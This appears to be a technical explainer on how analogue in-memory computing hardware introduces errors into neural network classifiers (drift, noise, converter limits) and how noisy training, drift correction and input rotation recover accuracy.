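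**Drift.** The amorphous material gradually conducts less:

G(t) = G(t₀) × (t/t₀)^−ν

Here t₀ is the time of the first measurement after programming, and ν is the drift exponent. With ν = 0.05, the conductance after one day is about 66% of its value at 20 seconds. It falls by about 11% with every tenfold increase in time, so the device loses the same fraction of its conductance between 20 and 200 seconds as between day 1 and day 10.

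If all the weights in a linear classifier without bias terms shrink by the same factor, the predicted class doesn't change, because all the scores shrink by that factor too. Deep networks tolerate this shrinkage less well, since each layer is trained on inputs of a certain size. Devices also drift at different rates. If the drift exponent ν varies between devices with a standard deviation of 0.01, weights that started equal differ by about 8% after a day, and no single correction factor can undo that.

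Wires have resistance, so a large current leaves less voltage for the devices. In the circuit simulations by Luquin and colleagues, this voltage loss was the largest error from the circuit itself. The loss depends on which other rows are active and changes during a multiplication as the shorter pulses end, but it is the same every time the same inputs are multiplied by the same weights.

Filippeschi, Brazzini and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Aware Model Design and Training of Silicon-based Analog Neural Networks*, measured similar effects on a 16 × 16 array that stores weights as charge in transistors. They switched on two rows separately and then together. The combined result was smaller than the sum of the separate results, and the gap was widest when the two rows were closest. Testing devices one at a time would therefore overestimate the weights that the classifier uses.

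The sum of 256 products of 8-bit numbers can need about 24 bits, but *On the Accuracy of Analog Neural Network Inference Accelerators* (2021) gives 8 bits as typical for the analogue-to-digital converter, because finer converters use too much energy. The converter therefore has to round the sum heavily.

Noise can also push a value to the wrong ADC level. In the simulations of *ASiM* (2024), SRAM arrays needed noise below 0.5 mV on a 1 V range to work on complex tasks. An 8-bit ADC has steps of 3.9 mV on that range, so if 0.5 mV is the standard deviation and each correct value lies in the middle of a step, only about one reading in 10,000 is wrong. Even such rare errors can matter, because these arrays process numbers one bit at a time, and an error of one level while processing the top bits grows many times larger when the chip combines the results.

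### What averaging can remove

If read noise has a standard deviation of σ_r and programming error one of σ_p, averaging k independent reads leaves an error of

√(σ_p² + σ_r²/k)

Suppose programming error is 3.0% of the largest weight and read noise is 2.3%. A single read then has a total error of 3.8%. Averaging 16 reads lowers this to 3.1% but takes 16 times as long. More averaging cannot lower it below the 3.0% programming error.

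Real read noise averages out more slowly than this. Much of it is 1/f noise, which is strongest at low frequencies, so a device that conducts too well in one read will probably do so in the next. Reads spread over several minutes would be more independent, but the device would drift in the meantime.

Some fixed errors cancel if a chip computes the same product twice, reversing the signs of both the input and the weight the second time. *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription* (Ambrogio, Narayanan and colleagues, 2023) describes a chip that stored each weight w in one pair of devices and −w in another. It multiplied the input x by w, then −x by −w, and added the results. The two products are equal, but fixed asymmetries in the circuits that collect the current cancel in the sum. The programming errors of the two pairs are independent, so they partly average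 out but do not cancel.

### A sum of 256 products

Suppose a class score is the sum of 256 products, the largest weight is 1, and each weight has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.038. If every input has size 0.5, the error in each product has a standard deviation of 0.019. The errors have random signs and partly cancel, so the standard deviation of their sum grows with the square root of the number of terms, giving 0.019 × √256 = 0.30. If all 256 errors had the same sign and a size of 0.019, they would add up to 4.9.

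Each class score has its own devices, so the error of the difference between two scores is 0.30 × √2 = 0.43. The chance that this error exceeds the margin is:

| Margin between the two classes | Chance that the order reverses |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 32% |
| 0.4 | 18% |
| 1.0 | 1.0% |
| 2.0 | 0.0002% |

For programming error, these figures are the share of chips that misclassify the input, rather than the share of runs. With a margin of 1.0, about one chip in a hundred gets this input wrong every time. A developer who tests one chip many times therefore learns little about other chips.

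The inputs to a row of 256 weights also need to be a reasonable size. If most are near zero, the products and their errors are small, but the ADC noise stays the same and can dominate.

### Measuring the error of a real array

Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh and colleagues (2022), in *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory*, measured all 64 arrays of an IBM chip called HERMES. Each array holds 256 × 256 weights. The procedure was:

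1. Program a random matrix of weights, W.
2. Send in 2,048 random input vectors and record the outputs.
3. Find the matrix Ŵ that best explains these outputs. Each output depends on 256 unknown weights, so there are eight measurements per unknown.
4. Use the difference between Ŵ and W to calculate the error that comes from wrong weights.
5. Attribute the rest to other causes, such as read noise, wire losses and an ADC that doesn't respond in exact proportion to the current.

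When each weight was stored in one device, nearly all the error came from inaccuracies in the weights. Using up to two devices per weight reduced this error enough for the other causes to become noticeable. The arrays were then about as precise as a digital circuit with weights between 3 and 4 bits, up from about 3 bits with one device.

To separate read noise from errors that repeat, which the fifth step does not do, a tester can send the same input many times without reprogramming the array. The spread of the outputs measures the read noise, and the difference between their average and the correct result measures the repeating error.

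Summ, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Noise*, measured errors on BrainScaleS-2, an analogue chip that multiplies a current by a pulse length and collects the charge. They ran 100 multiplications, each with a new random matrix and input. They calculated the gain, which is the median ratio of the chip's outputs to the exact results. After correcting for it, they calculated the mean and standard deviation of the error at each output. They treated the mean as the fixed error and the standard deviation as noise.

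The noise was larger than the fixed error at most outputs, but much smaller at a few. The standard deviation probably overstates the random part of the error, though, because the weights and inputs changed on every run. Errors caused by particular weights or inputs therefore also varied between runs, even though they would recur exactly if the chip repeated the same calculation.

Layers too large for the array accumulate more noise because they need several passes. In a speech classifier on the same chip, the first layer had 2,560 inputs and needed 20 passes through 128 rows. Its noise had a standard deviation of 5.4, compared with 1.5 and 1.7 in the two layers that fitted in one pass. The layers also used different gain settings and numbers of repeated inputs, so the number of passes doesn't explain the whole difference.

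### Temperature and time

Summ and colleagues then heated the chip with a heat gun from about 40 °C to 90 °C in six minutes and let it cool, measuring every ten seconds. Both the noise and the gain fell as the temperature rose, and the ratio of noise to signal increased slightly. Most of the added error came from shifts in the outputs' fixed errors. These shifts differed in size and direction from output to output, and one output that had been far off at 40 °C improved.

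When the team trained a speech classifier in simulation, its accuracy peaked near the temperature at which they had calibrated the chip, whether that was 40, 60 or 80 °C. Simply adding more random noise to a simulation would therefore misrepresent a hot chip. All these measurements come from one device, and Klein (2025) notes in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* that analogue imperfections also differ between devices.

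Heat changes the conductance of phase-change memory. *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads* (Syed, Coccia and colleagues, 2026) describes this change with the Arrhenius equation, in which conductance is proportional to e^(−E/kT). T is the absolute temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant and E is the activation energy, which determines how strongly the device reacts to heat. Amorphous material of the kind used in the paper has an activation energy of 0.29 electronvolts, so warming it from 25 °C to 35 °C raises its conductance by about 44%.

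The new IBM device places a thin conducting layer beside the phase-change material, so that much of the current bypasses the amorphous part. In 27 devices, this lowered the average activation energy to about 0.10 electronvolts, at which the same warming raises the conductance by only 13%. The layer also reduces drift. In one version of the device, the median drift exponent was 0.006, so the conductance would still be about 95% of its original value after a day instead of 66%.

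An array of 80 of these devices multiplied with more than 5 bits of effective precision, compared with the 3 to 4 bits that Syed and colleagues give as typical. An array this small puts far less current through its wires than a full-sized one would. All the inputs had the same voltage, and the team did not run a classifier.

Arrays that store weights as charge also change over time, because the charge leaks. Brazzini, Filippeschi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Impact of Retention Loss on Inference Accuracy*, measured this leakage in a 65 nm array and used the results to simulate two image classifiers. With corrections in both the circuit and the network, the simulated accuracy after 60 days was within 2 to 4% of the original.

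### Accuracy on physical chips

Joshi and colleagues programmed all 361,722 weights of a ResNet-32 image classifier into phase-change devices, then ran the network in software using the conductances they read back. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 93.75%, compared with 93.87% for the original network. Without drift correction, it fell to 10%, no better than guessing, in about 1,000 seconds. The weights had shrunk by only about 20% by then, given the average drift exponent of 0.06 measured on these devices. But the loss compounds from layer to layer. In a plain chain of 30 layers, a factor of 0.8 per layer would leave about 0.1% of the signal. With one correction factor per layer, accuracy stayed above 92.6% for a day.

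This experiment included programming error, read noise and drift, but not wire losses during a full multiplication or converter errors. Le Gallo and colleagues included those as well when they ran a ResNet-9 on the HERMES chip, which computed all the multiplications and activation functions. The network reached 92.81% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Most of the accuracy loss came from weight errors, while rounding in the digital parts lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.3 points. A simulation with only these two errors nearly matched the measured accuracy.

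Ambrogio and colleagues' speech chip recognised 12 classes of spoken keyword with 86.14% accuracy. In *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing* (2024), Lammie, Büchel and colleagues ran another small ResNet on HERMES. The table's last column shows how many more mistakes each network made on the hardware than in software.

| Measurement | Task | In software | With the hardware | Increase in mistakes |
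|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joshi and colleagues, weights only | CIFAR-10 | 93.87% | 93.75% | 2% |
| Le Gallo and colleagues, one device per weight | CIFAR-10 | 93.67% | 92.23% | 23% |
| Le Gallo and colleagues, up to two devices | CIFAR-10 | 93.67% | 92.81% | 14% |
| Ambrogio and colleagues | Spoken keywords | 86.75% | 86.14% | 5% |
| Lammie and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 88.42% | 84.31% | 35% |

The two ResNets on HERMES chips lost 0.9 and 4.1 points of accuracy on the same task. They differed in design and training, so a developer cannot look up a single accuracy loss for a chip. All the networks in the table were trained with simulated noise, and networks trained without it would probably have lost more.

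Larger networks can work on analogue hardware too. Ambrogio and colleagues spread a speech-transcription network with 45 million weights over five chips and kept 98.1% of its software accuracy without retraining it for the hardware. They left one small layer in software because it was especially sensitive to errors.

*A compute-in-memory chip based on resistive random-access memory* (Wan, Kubendran and colleagues, 2022) presented NeuRRAM, a working chip whose memory devices change their resistance without a phase-change material. The review *Resistive Switching Devices for Neuromorphic Computing* gives its accuracy on spoken commands as 84.7%. This can't be compared directly with the 86.14% above, because the networks differ.

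These are laboratory results. HERMES, for example, sat on a test board with its own cooling and precise voltage supplies, and an FPGA carried data between layers. A battery-powered device in a hot car would expose the chip to temperature changes like those that shifted the errors on BrainScaleS-2.

### Noise and attacks on the input

An attacker looking for small changes to an image that will fool a classifier usually needs to predict how the classifier will respond, and analogue noise makes that harder. Lammie and colleagues tested this on HERMES with three attacks, one of which changes a single pixel. All three succeeded less often on the chip than on the software versions of the network or on a simulated digital accelerator with 4-bit weights.

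For these tests, the team designed the altered images on a simulation of the chip. They also tried two of the attacks with full access to the real chip, using 1,000 images. These attacks worked better than those designed on the simulation, but less well than attacks on the digital accelerator.

The team used simulations to find out which noise was protecting the network. They adjusted each source until it lowered ordinary accuracy by five points. At that level, noise added to the outputs of the arrays protected the network better than noise in the weights. The protection was the same whether the noise changed at every read or stayed fixed after programming.

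The chip can have a lower attack success rate than the original network in software without being more accurate under attack. The success rate counts only images that the classifier labels correctly before the attack, which were 84.31% of images for the chip and 88.42% for the software. If an attack fooled the software on half of these images, the software would still label 44.2% of all images correctly. The chip would do better only if the attack succeeded less than 47.6% of the time. On ordinary images, the noise only reduces accuracy. Lammie and colleagues expect the noise to give less protection against attacks as analogue devices become more precise.

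## Preparing a classifier for analogue hardware

Drift shrinks the weights in a phase-change array at roughly similar rates, so a simple digital correction can undo much of its effect. Programming errors and read noise differ from device to device, which makes them harder to correct afterwards. A developer can retrain the network to tolerate these errors, or store its weights in a form that makes each error less harmful.

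### Correcting drift and setting the converters

Joshi and colleagues correct drift with one gain factor per layer. The chip applies a fixed test voltage to the rows of the array, adds up the column currents, and compares the sum with the value expected just after programming. If the current has fallen from 500 to 400 microamperes, the layer's outputs need a gain of 500/400, or 1.25. The test needs no images, and the gain can merge with the scaling that the normalisation layer already does, so it adds no work to inference. In the ResNet-32 experiment, software calculated the gains from conductances it had read from the chip.

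A single gain cannot compensate for devices that drift at different speeds, so the team also recalibrated the normalisation statistics. Batch normalisation uses an average and a standard deviation recorded during training, and drift makes both out of date. During recalibration, the network classifies a set of stored images, and the software updates both statistics separately for each output channel.

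Each batch of images replaces part of the old value. With n batches, each update keeps a share of 0.015^(1/n), so 1.5% of the original value remains at the end. The team used 13 batches of 200 images, for which the share is 72%. Recalibration raised ResNet-32's accuracy after a day to 93.5%, from 92.6% with the gain factors alone. In a simulation of a larger network on ImageNet, it added 7 percentage points after a year and needed only 1,300 images.

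The device has to store these images and repeat the recalibration as drift continues. Karfakis and Gupta simulated a ResNet-50 recalibrated only once, one second after programming. Five days later, its ImageNet accuracy was 7.2% on phase-change memory and 42.7% on resistive memory. Joshi and colleagues suggest that recalibration could also correct for temperature changes, but didn't test this.

The converters also need suitable ranges. Joshi and colleagues ran 10,000 training images through the network and set each range to the 99.995th percentile of the values, which clips about one value in 20,000. With 8-bit converters, this reduced accuracy by less than 0.05 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and less than 0.15 on ImageNet.

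The range of the digital-to-analogue converter (DAC), which turns a layer's inputs into voltages or pulses, also affects the error in the layer's outputs. Rasch, Mackin and colleagues (2023), in *Hardware-aware training for large-scale and diverse deep learning inference workloads*, simulated an array whose outputs were typically off by about 15%. A DAC range too narrow for the inputs raised this to more than 35%. To find a suitable range, they averaged the largest input in each of 500 batches and then let training adjust the result.

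### Noisy training step by step

Noisy training exposes a network to simulated analogue errors, much as random bit error training exposes it to flipped bits. Joshi and colleagues used this procedure:

1. Start from a network that already works well without noise.
2. Measure the typical conductance error of the devices and divide it by the largest usable conductance. For their chip, this was 3.8%.
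3. Add fresh Gaussian noise to every weight before each forward pass. Its standard deviation is 3.8% of the largest weight in the layer, so if that weight is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.019.
4. Calculate the loss from the noisy outputs, but use the clean weights to calculate the gradient and make the update.
5. Clip each layer's weights to about two standard deviations on either side of zero.
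6. Recalculate the noise from the new largest weight, and repeat.

Clipping prevents a few outliers from increasing the noise on every other weight in the layer. Omitting any one of the clipping, the pretrained starting point or the adjusted learning rate lowered accuracy by at least one point.

In simulations of programming the weights into phase-change memory, the network trained with noise reached 93.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A network trained with 4-bit weights lost more than a percentage point, and one with ordinary training lost the most. On ImageNet, training with noise gave accuracy about 6 points higher than both alternatives. Retraining took up to 150 passes through the CIFAR-10 training data but ten through ImageNet. It mainly changed the normalisation parameters, while the weights stayed close to their original values.

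More detailed simulations add other errors. The recipe in *Optimised weight programming for analogue memory-based deep neural networks* (2022) includes new weight noise for every batch, 8-bit inputs, 10-bit outputs, read noise and voltage loss along the wires. It leaves out drift because the passage of time is hard to represent in the loss function. *Toward Software-Equivalent Accuracy on Transformer-Based Deep Neural Networks With Analog Memory Devices* (2021) also trains without drift and corrects for it during inference.

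Rasch and colleagues applied noisy training to 11 networks and simulated running them on phase-change memory. For comparison, they also tested the networks with their original weights, fitting only the converter ranges, output scales and normalisation layers. The table shows the share of wrong answers for five of the networks.

| Network and task | In software | Original weights, after 1 hour | Noisy training, after 1 hour | Noisy training, after 1 year |
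|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | 5.8% | 13.1% | 7.0% | 8.6% |
| WideResNet-16, CIFAR-100 | 20.0% | 25.1% | 19.8% | 21.1% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 23.9% | 36.5% | 24.8% | 27.2% |
| DenseNet-121, ImageNet | 25.6% | 35.6% | 27.0% | 30.9% |
| RNN-T, speech transcription | 11.8% | 12.3% | 12.4% | 12.8% |

The convolutional networks needed noisy training, while the speech network did just as well without it. A developer can therefore start with corrections that don't require retraining, and retrain only if the simulated loss is too large.

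### How strong the noise should be

Training noise should roughly match the noise of the device. In tests by Joshi and colleagues, slightly too much training noise did no harm, but with training noise above 8% of the largest weight, the network could no longer reach its normal accuracy even on perfect hardware. When training and device noise were equal, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by no more than half a percentage point at noise levels up to 5%. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by more than half a point at only 1.2% noise. Keeping the first and last layers digital recovered over a point, and these layers do only about 3% of the multiplications.

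A device can also turn out noisier than the simulation used for training. Rasch and colleagues increased the simulated device noise after training until each network lost 1% of its advantage over guessing. The image classifier ResNet-18 reached that point at 1.2 times the expected noise level, while a network for predicting text reached it at 3.3 times.

The type of error also matters. For the same average error in a multiplication, noise in the inputs and outputs of an array reduced accuracy more than errors in the weights. Training with weight noise alone therefore leaves out some of the most harmful errors. Having as few as 0.05% of devices stuck at their highest conductance also noticeably affected some large convolutional networks.

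### Quantisation compared with noisy training

Training with coarse rounding might also teach a network to ignore small errors. Wang, Borras and colleagues (2025), in *On Hardening DNNs against Noisy Computations*, compared this with noisy training on CIFAR-10. They added Gaussian noise of the same strength after every layer and measured the midpoint noise level, at which accuracy falls halfway from its highest value to chance. A ten-class network whose highest accuracy is 87% reaches this midpoint when its accuracy falls to 48.5%.

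| Training | Midpoint noise, VGG-11 | Midpoint noise, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 32-bit | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| 4-bit, separate step sizes for activations | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| 4-bit, best single step size for activations | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| Noisy training | 2.96 | 3.02 |

Quantisation helped only when all activations shared one fairly large step size. This reduced VGG-11's noise-free accuracy from 87.7% to 78.3%, and the network stopped working when the step size increased from 2 to 3. ResNet-18 lost only half a point. Combining quantisation with noisy training did not change the networks' robustness, so a developer can still use a quantised model to save memory.

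The advantage of noisy training is probably smaller in practice. The team tested each noise level on a network trained at exactly that level, so no single network achieved all the results in the last row. The noise also had a fixed size, so a network could become more tolerant by producing larger activations. A real array can't increase its signals indefinitely, because its devices and converters have limited ranges.

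### Varying the noise during training

The same group addressed changing noise levels in a second study. Wang, Borras and colleagues (2025), in *Variance-Aware Noisy Training*, draw a new noise level for each training image:

σ_image ~ N(0.45 × σ_device, θ), with θ ≈ 0.4 × σ_device

Here σ_device is the measured noise level, and N(a, b) is a Gaussian distribution with mean a and standard deviation b. If σ_device is 1, most images get less noise than the device produces, and about one in twelve gets more. The team chose these settings to keep accuracy at the expected noise level about the same as with ordinary noisy training.

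They tested noise levels from 0.1 to 3.0 and plotted accuracy against noise. Their robustness score is the area under this curve, as a percentage of the area they would get by training a separate network for each noise level. The score, which is not an accuracy, rose from 72.3% to 97.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 38.5% to 89.9% on Tiny ImageNet. The next table shows that the benefit for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 depends strongly on the expected noise.

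| Expected noise level | Score with ordinary noisy training | Score with varied noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 37.9% | 43.2% |
| 0.3 | 48.1% | 51.8% |
| 0.5 | 58.6% | 86.5% |
| 0.9 | 71.0% | 94.1% |
| 1.5 | 82.0% | 97.5% |

The score is higher for classifiers that tolerate extreme changes in noise, such as a rise from an expected level of 0.5 to 3.0. If the noise varies by only 20%, ordinary noisy training may be good enough, which would fit Joshi and colleagues' finding that the training noise doesn't have to be exact.

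Varied noise also doesn't fully model a changing chip. When Summ and colleagues heated BrainScaleS-2, most of the added error came from shifts in the chip's fixed errors, but this method changes only the strength of random noise. The method was tested only in simulation.

### Realistic errors with a simplified gradient

A detailed hardware simulation can contain steps that have no useful gradient, such as rounding, where a tiny change in a weight usually leaves the result the same and occasionally makes it jump. In *Extending Straight-Through Estimation for Robust Neural Networks on Analog CIM Hardware*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use the simulation to calculate a layer's output but leave it out when calculating the gradient.

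If a layer's exact output is 2.0 and the simulated hardware produces 2.3, the program treats the difference of 0.3 as a constant and adds it to the exact output. The next layer receives 2.3, so the loss reflects the hardware error, but the gradient describes how the weights affect the exact output. The simulation can therefore include converter rounding, uneven device responses, heat and wire losses without differentiating them.

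On CIFAR-10, this improved the accuracy of four simulated networks by 1.4 to 5.3 points. VGG-11 gained the most, reaching 89.9% at the highest noise level. It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from the simplified gradient, because the paper describes the comparison networks both as baselines and as networks trained with standard noise-aware training.

A training step took 0.61 seconds, compared with 0.14 seconds without any hardware errors. It took 1.17 seconds when the program also calculated gradients through the simulation. Peak memory use was 38% lower than when the program calculated those gradients.

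Ignoring part of the gradient can mislead training when an output goes beyond the range of the ADC. If the ADC's maximum is 6, raising an output from 7 to 8 changes nothing, but training with the simplified gradient may still push the output up. The simplification changes little for independent noise added to the weights, as in the basic procedure, because that noise doesn't depend on the weight.

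### Designs that training could not rescue

Noisy training works much better for some network designs than for others. For *AnalogNAS-Bench*, Bessalah, Abdelmoumen and colleagues (2025) trained 15,625 small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and simulated them on phase-change memory. Each network repeats a block with six connections. There are 5⁶ designs because each connection performs one of five operations: a 3 × 3 convolution, a 1 × 1 convolution, average pooling, a skip connection that passes its input on unchanged, or no connection.

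| Condition | Median accuracy | Middle half of the designs |
|---|---|---|
| In software | 90.4% | 87.5–91.8% |
| On simulated analogue hardware | 60.7% | 34.0–75.4% |
| The same, after noisy training | 85.5% | 81.7–87.6% |

Accuracy in software was a poor predictor of accuracy on the noisy hardware. The rank correlation was 0.33, so the network with the higher software accuracy was also more accurate on the hardware in only about two thirds of pairs. After noisy training, this share rose to about five sixths. Accuracy after 8-bit quantisation was an equally poor predictor.

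Accuracy also depended on the order of operations. Two designs with the same six operations in different places reached 86% and 44% on the noisy hardware.

In the tolerant designs, 1 × 1 convolutions made up 9.5% of operations, compared with 26.1% in the less tolerant ones. Bessalah and colleagues point out that these convolutions use less of the array. With 32 input channels, a 1 × 1 convolution sums 32 products and a 3 × 3 convolution sums 288, so the same output noise is larger relative to the sum in the 1 × 1 convolution.

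Some designs that were over 90% accurate in software fell below 20% on the noisy hardware and stayed below 40% after training with noise. These designs relied heavily on 1 × 1 convolutions and often contained paths made only of pooling and skip connections, which have no weights for training to adjust. A few skip connections did help when combined with 3 × 3 convolutions.

Choosing a suitable network design also reduces the effect of drift. The best network after a simulated day had an accuracy of 90.5%, which varied by only 0.8 points over a month. A network found by random search was almost as accurate after a day, at 89.9%, but varied by 3.7 points over the month. A developer should therefore compare candidates over the whole period between reprogrammings.

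The results come from one dataset, one family of small networks and one simulated device, so the preference for 3 × 3 convolutions may not hold for larger classifiers.

### Centring and rotating the calculation

In November 2026, Karfakis and Gupta published a method that requires no retraining. They change how the array represents a layer, then reverse the change digitally. On perfect hardware, the layer would give exactly the same outputs as before.

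The first change is to centre the inputs. Suppose an input varies between 2 and 4, with an average of 3. Subtracting 3 means the array receives values between −1 and 1. The average input always contributes the same amount to the output, so software can calculate that amount in advance and add it after the ADC. This keeps the constant part of the calculation free from analogue errors.

The second change is a rotation, which mixes several values without altering the sum of their squares. A Hadamard matrix does this using only additions, subtractions and one overall scale factor. For four values, one such matrix R has the rows:

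- ½ × (1, 1, 1, −1)
- ½ × (1, 1, −1, 1)
- ½ × (1, −1, 1, 1)
- ½ × (−1, 1, 1, 1)

Suppose the correct outputs of four columns are 6.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. The columns share a 4-bit ADC range with seven steps on each side of zero. The large value forces the steps to be coarse, so the three small values round to zero. If the array stores RW instead of the weights W, the columns produce the rotated outputs directly:

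| | Without rotation | With rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Values at the ADC | 6.6, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 3.5, 3.5, 3.5, −2.7 |
| ADC range and step | ±7, step 1 | ±3.5, step 0.5 |
| Rounded values | 7, 0, 0, 0 | 3.5, 3.5, 3.5, −2.5 |
| After undoing the rotation | 7, 0, 0, 0 | 6.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Size of each error | 0.4 | 0.1 |

This example is unusually favourable because three of the rotated values fall exactly on a step. Halving the step normally halves the typical error. Rotating a larger block can help more, since a single peak spread over 256 values becomes 16 times smaller.

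Spreading out large weights reduces the effect of device errors in the same way. Suppose the four numbers are weights and the largest, 6.6, corresponds to a conductance of 25 μS. An error of 1 μS then changes a weight by 6.6/25, or 0.26. After rotation, the largest weight is 3.5. If that weight now corresponds to 25 μS, the same conductance error changes a weight by 0.14. Undoing the rotation redistributes the errors but doesn't increase the sum of their squares.

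A complete layer uses a rotation R_out for the outputs and another, R_in, for the inputs. With average input μ, the calculation is:

Wx = R_outᵀ × (R_out W R_inᵀ) × R_in(x − μ) + Wμ

The array stores the matrix in the first pair of brackets. Digital circuits centre and rotate the inputs, undo the output rotation (the ᵀ marks the reverse rotation) and add Wμ.

Rotation could also do harm by concentrating evenly spread values. Applying R to 3.5, 3.5, 3.5 and −2.7 would turn them back into one large value and three small ones. This is a particular danger for errors shared by all columns, such as those from an inaccurate reference current. Many Hadamard matrices have a row of equal entries, which can combine 256 equal errors into one error 16 times as large as each. For the outputs, Karfakis and Gupta therefore use matrices like R, whose rows each sum to 1 and so leave equal errors unchanged.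 In a simulation with a fixed reference, a vision transformer reached 82.7% accuracy with these matrices and 0.0% with ordinary ones.

When a layer is too large for one array, the method rotates the inputs for each array separately. Rotating them together would spread one large input across all the arrays and widen every ADC range.

### What the method recovered in simulation

Karfakis and Gupta tested the method on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that classifies ImageNet photographs with 84.5% accuracy in software. The simulated arrays had 512 rows and columns, 8-bit DACs, and one ADC range each. On resistive memory with 6-bit ADCs, the unmodified network reached 37.4% a day after programming. With the method, it reached 82.9%. The results on phase-change memory were similar:

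| ADC precision | Unmodified | With centring and rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 4.0% | 80.2% |
| 6 bits | 44.1% | 82.2% |
| 8 bits | 44.4% | 82.5% |

Increasing the ADC precision from 6 to 8 bits barely improved the unmodified network, so device errors probably caused most of its remaining loss. Adding voltage loss along the wires changed the method's accuracy by less than 0.4 points, even at twice the usual wire resistance.

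Rotating the outputs produced most of the improvement. Centring made almost no difference to ViT-B/16 once both rotations were applied, but it helped ResNet-50, whose inputs have a larger constant part. Over five days without reprogramming, the vision networks lost at most 1.7 points.

The method's accuracy was also close to that of noisy training. In a simulation with the settings used by Rasch and colleagues, the method gave ResNet-50 on phase-change memory an accuracy of 73.7% after a day, compared with 74.7% for noisy training and 61.3% for the unmodified network. With a model of the NeuRRAM chip's resistive memory, the method was slightly more accurate than noisy training, at 72.8% compared with 72.4%.

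The extra digital work is less than 1% of all operations. Rotating 256 values takes about seven additions per value. The operation count leaves out data movement, and a digital operation can use more energy than an analogue one, so the extra work's share of the chip's energy could be higher than its share of operations.

### Choosing between the approaches

Noisy training is the best-supported choice for a developer who has the training data, because the networks that ran on the HERMES and speech-recognition chips were trained this way. Centring and rotation suit a developer who has only a trained model and a small set of images. Phase-change memory needs a drift correction in either case. The published comparisons treat rotation and noisy training as alternatives, so they don't show whether using both would improve accuracy further.

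| Approach | Data needed | Training cost | Extra digital work during inference | Tested on a chip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift gain | None | None | None if merged with normalisation | Yes, using weights read from a chip |
| Recalibrated statistics | 1,300 to 2,600 images | None | None between calibrations | Yes, using weights read from a chip |
| Noisy training | Training set | 10 passes on ImageNet, up to 150 on CIFAR-10 | None | Yes, including complete networks |
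| Varied noise | Training set | 400 passes, as for ordinary noisy training in the same study | None | No |
| Realistic errors, simplified gradient | Training set | About 4.5 times as long per step as training without noise | None | No |
| Choosing a tolerant design | Training set | Training and comparing many networks | Depends on the design | No |
| Centring and rotation | About 2,000 images | None | Under 1% of all operations | No |
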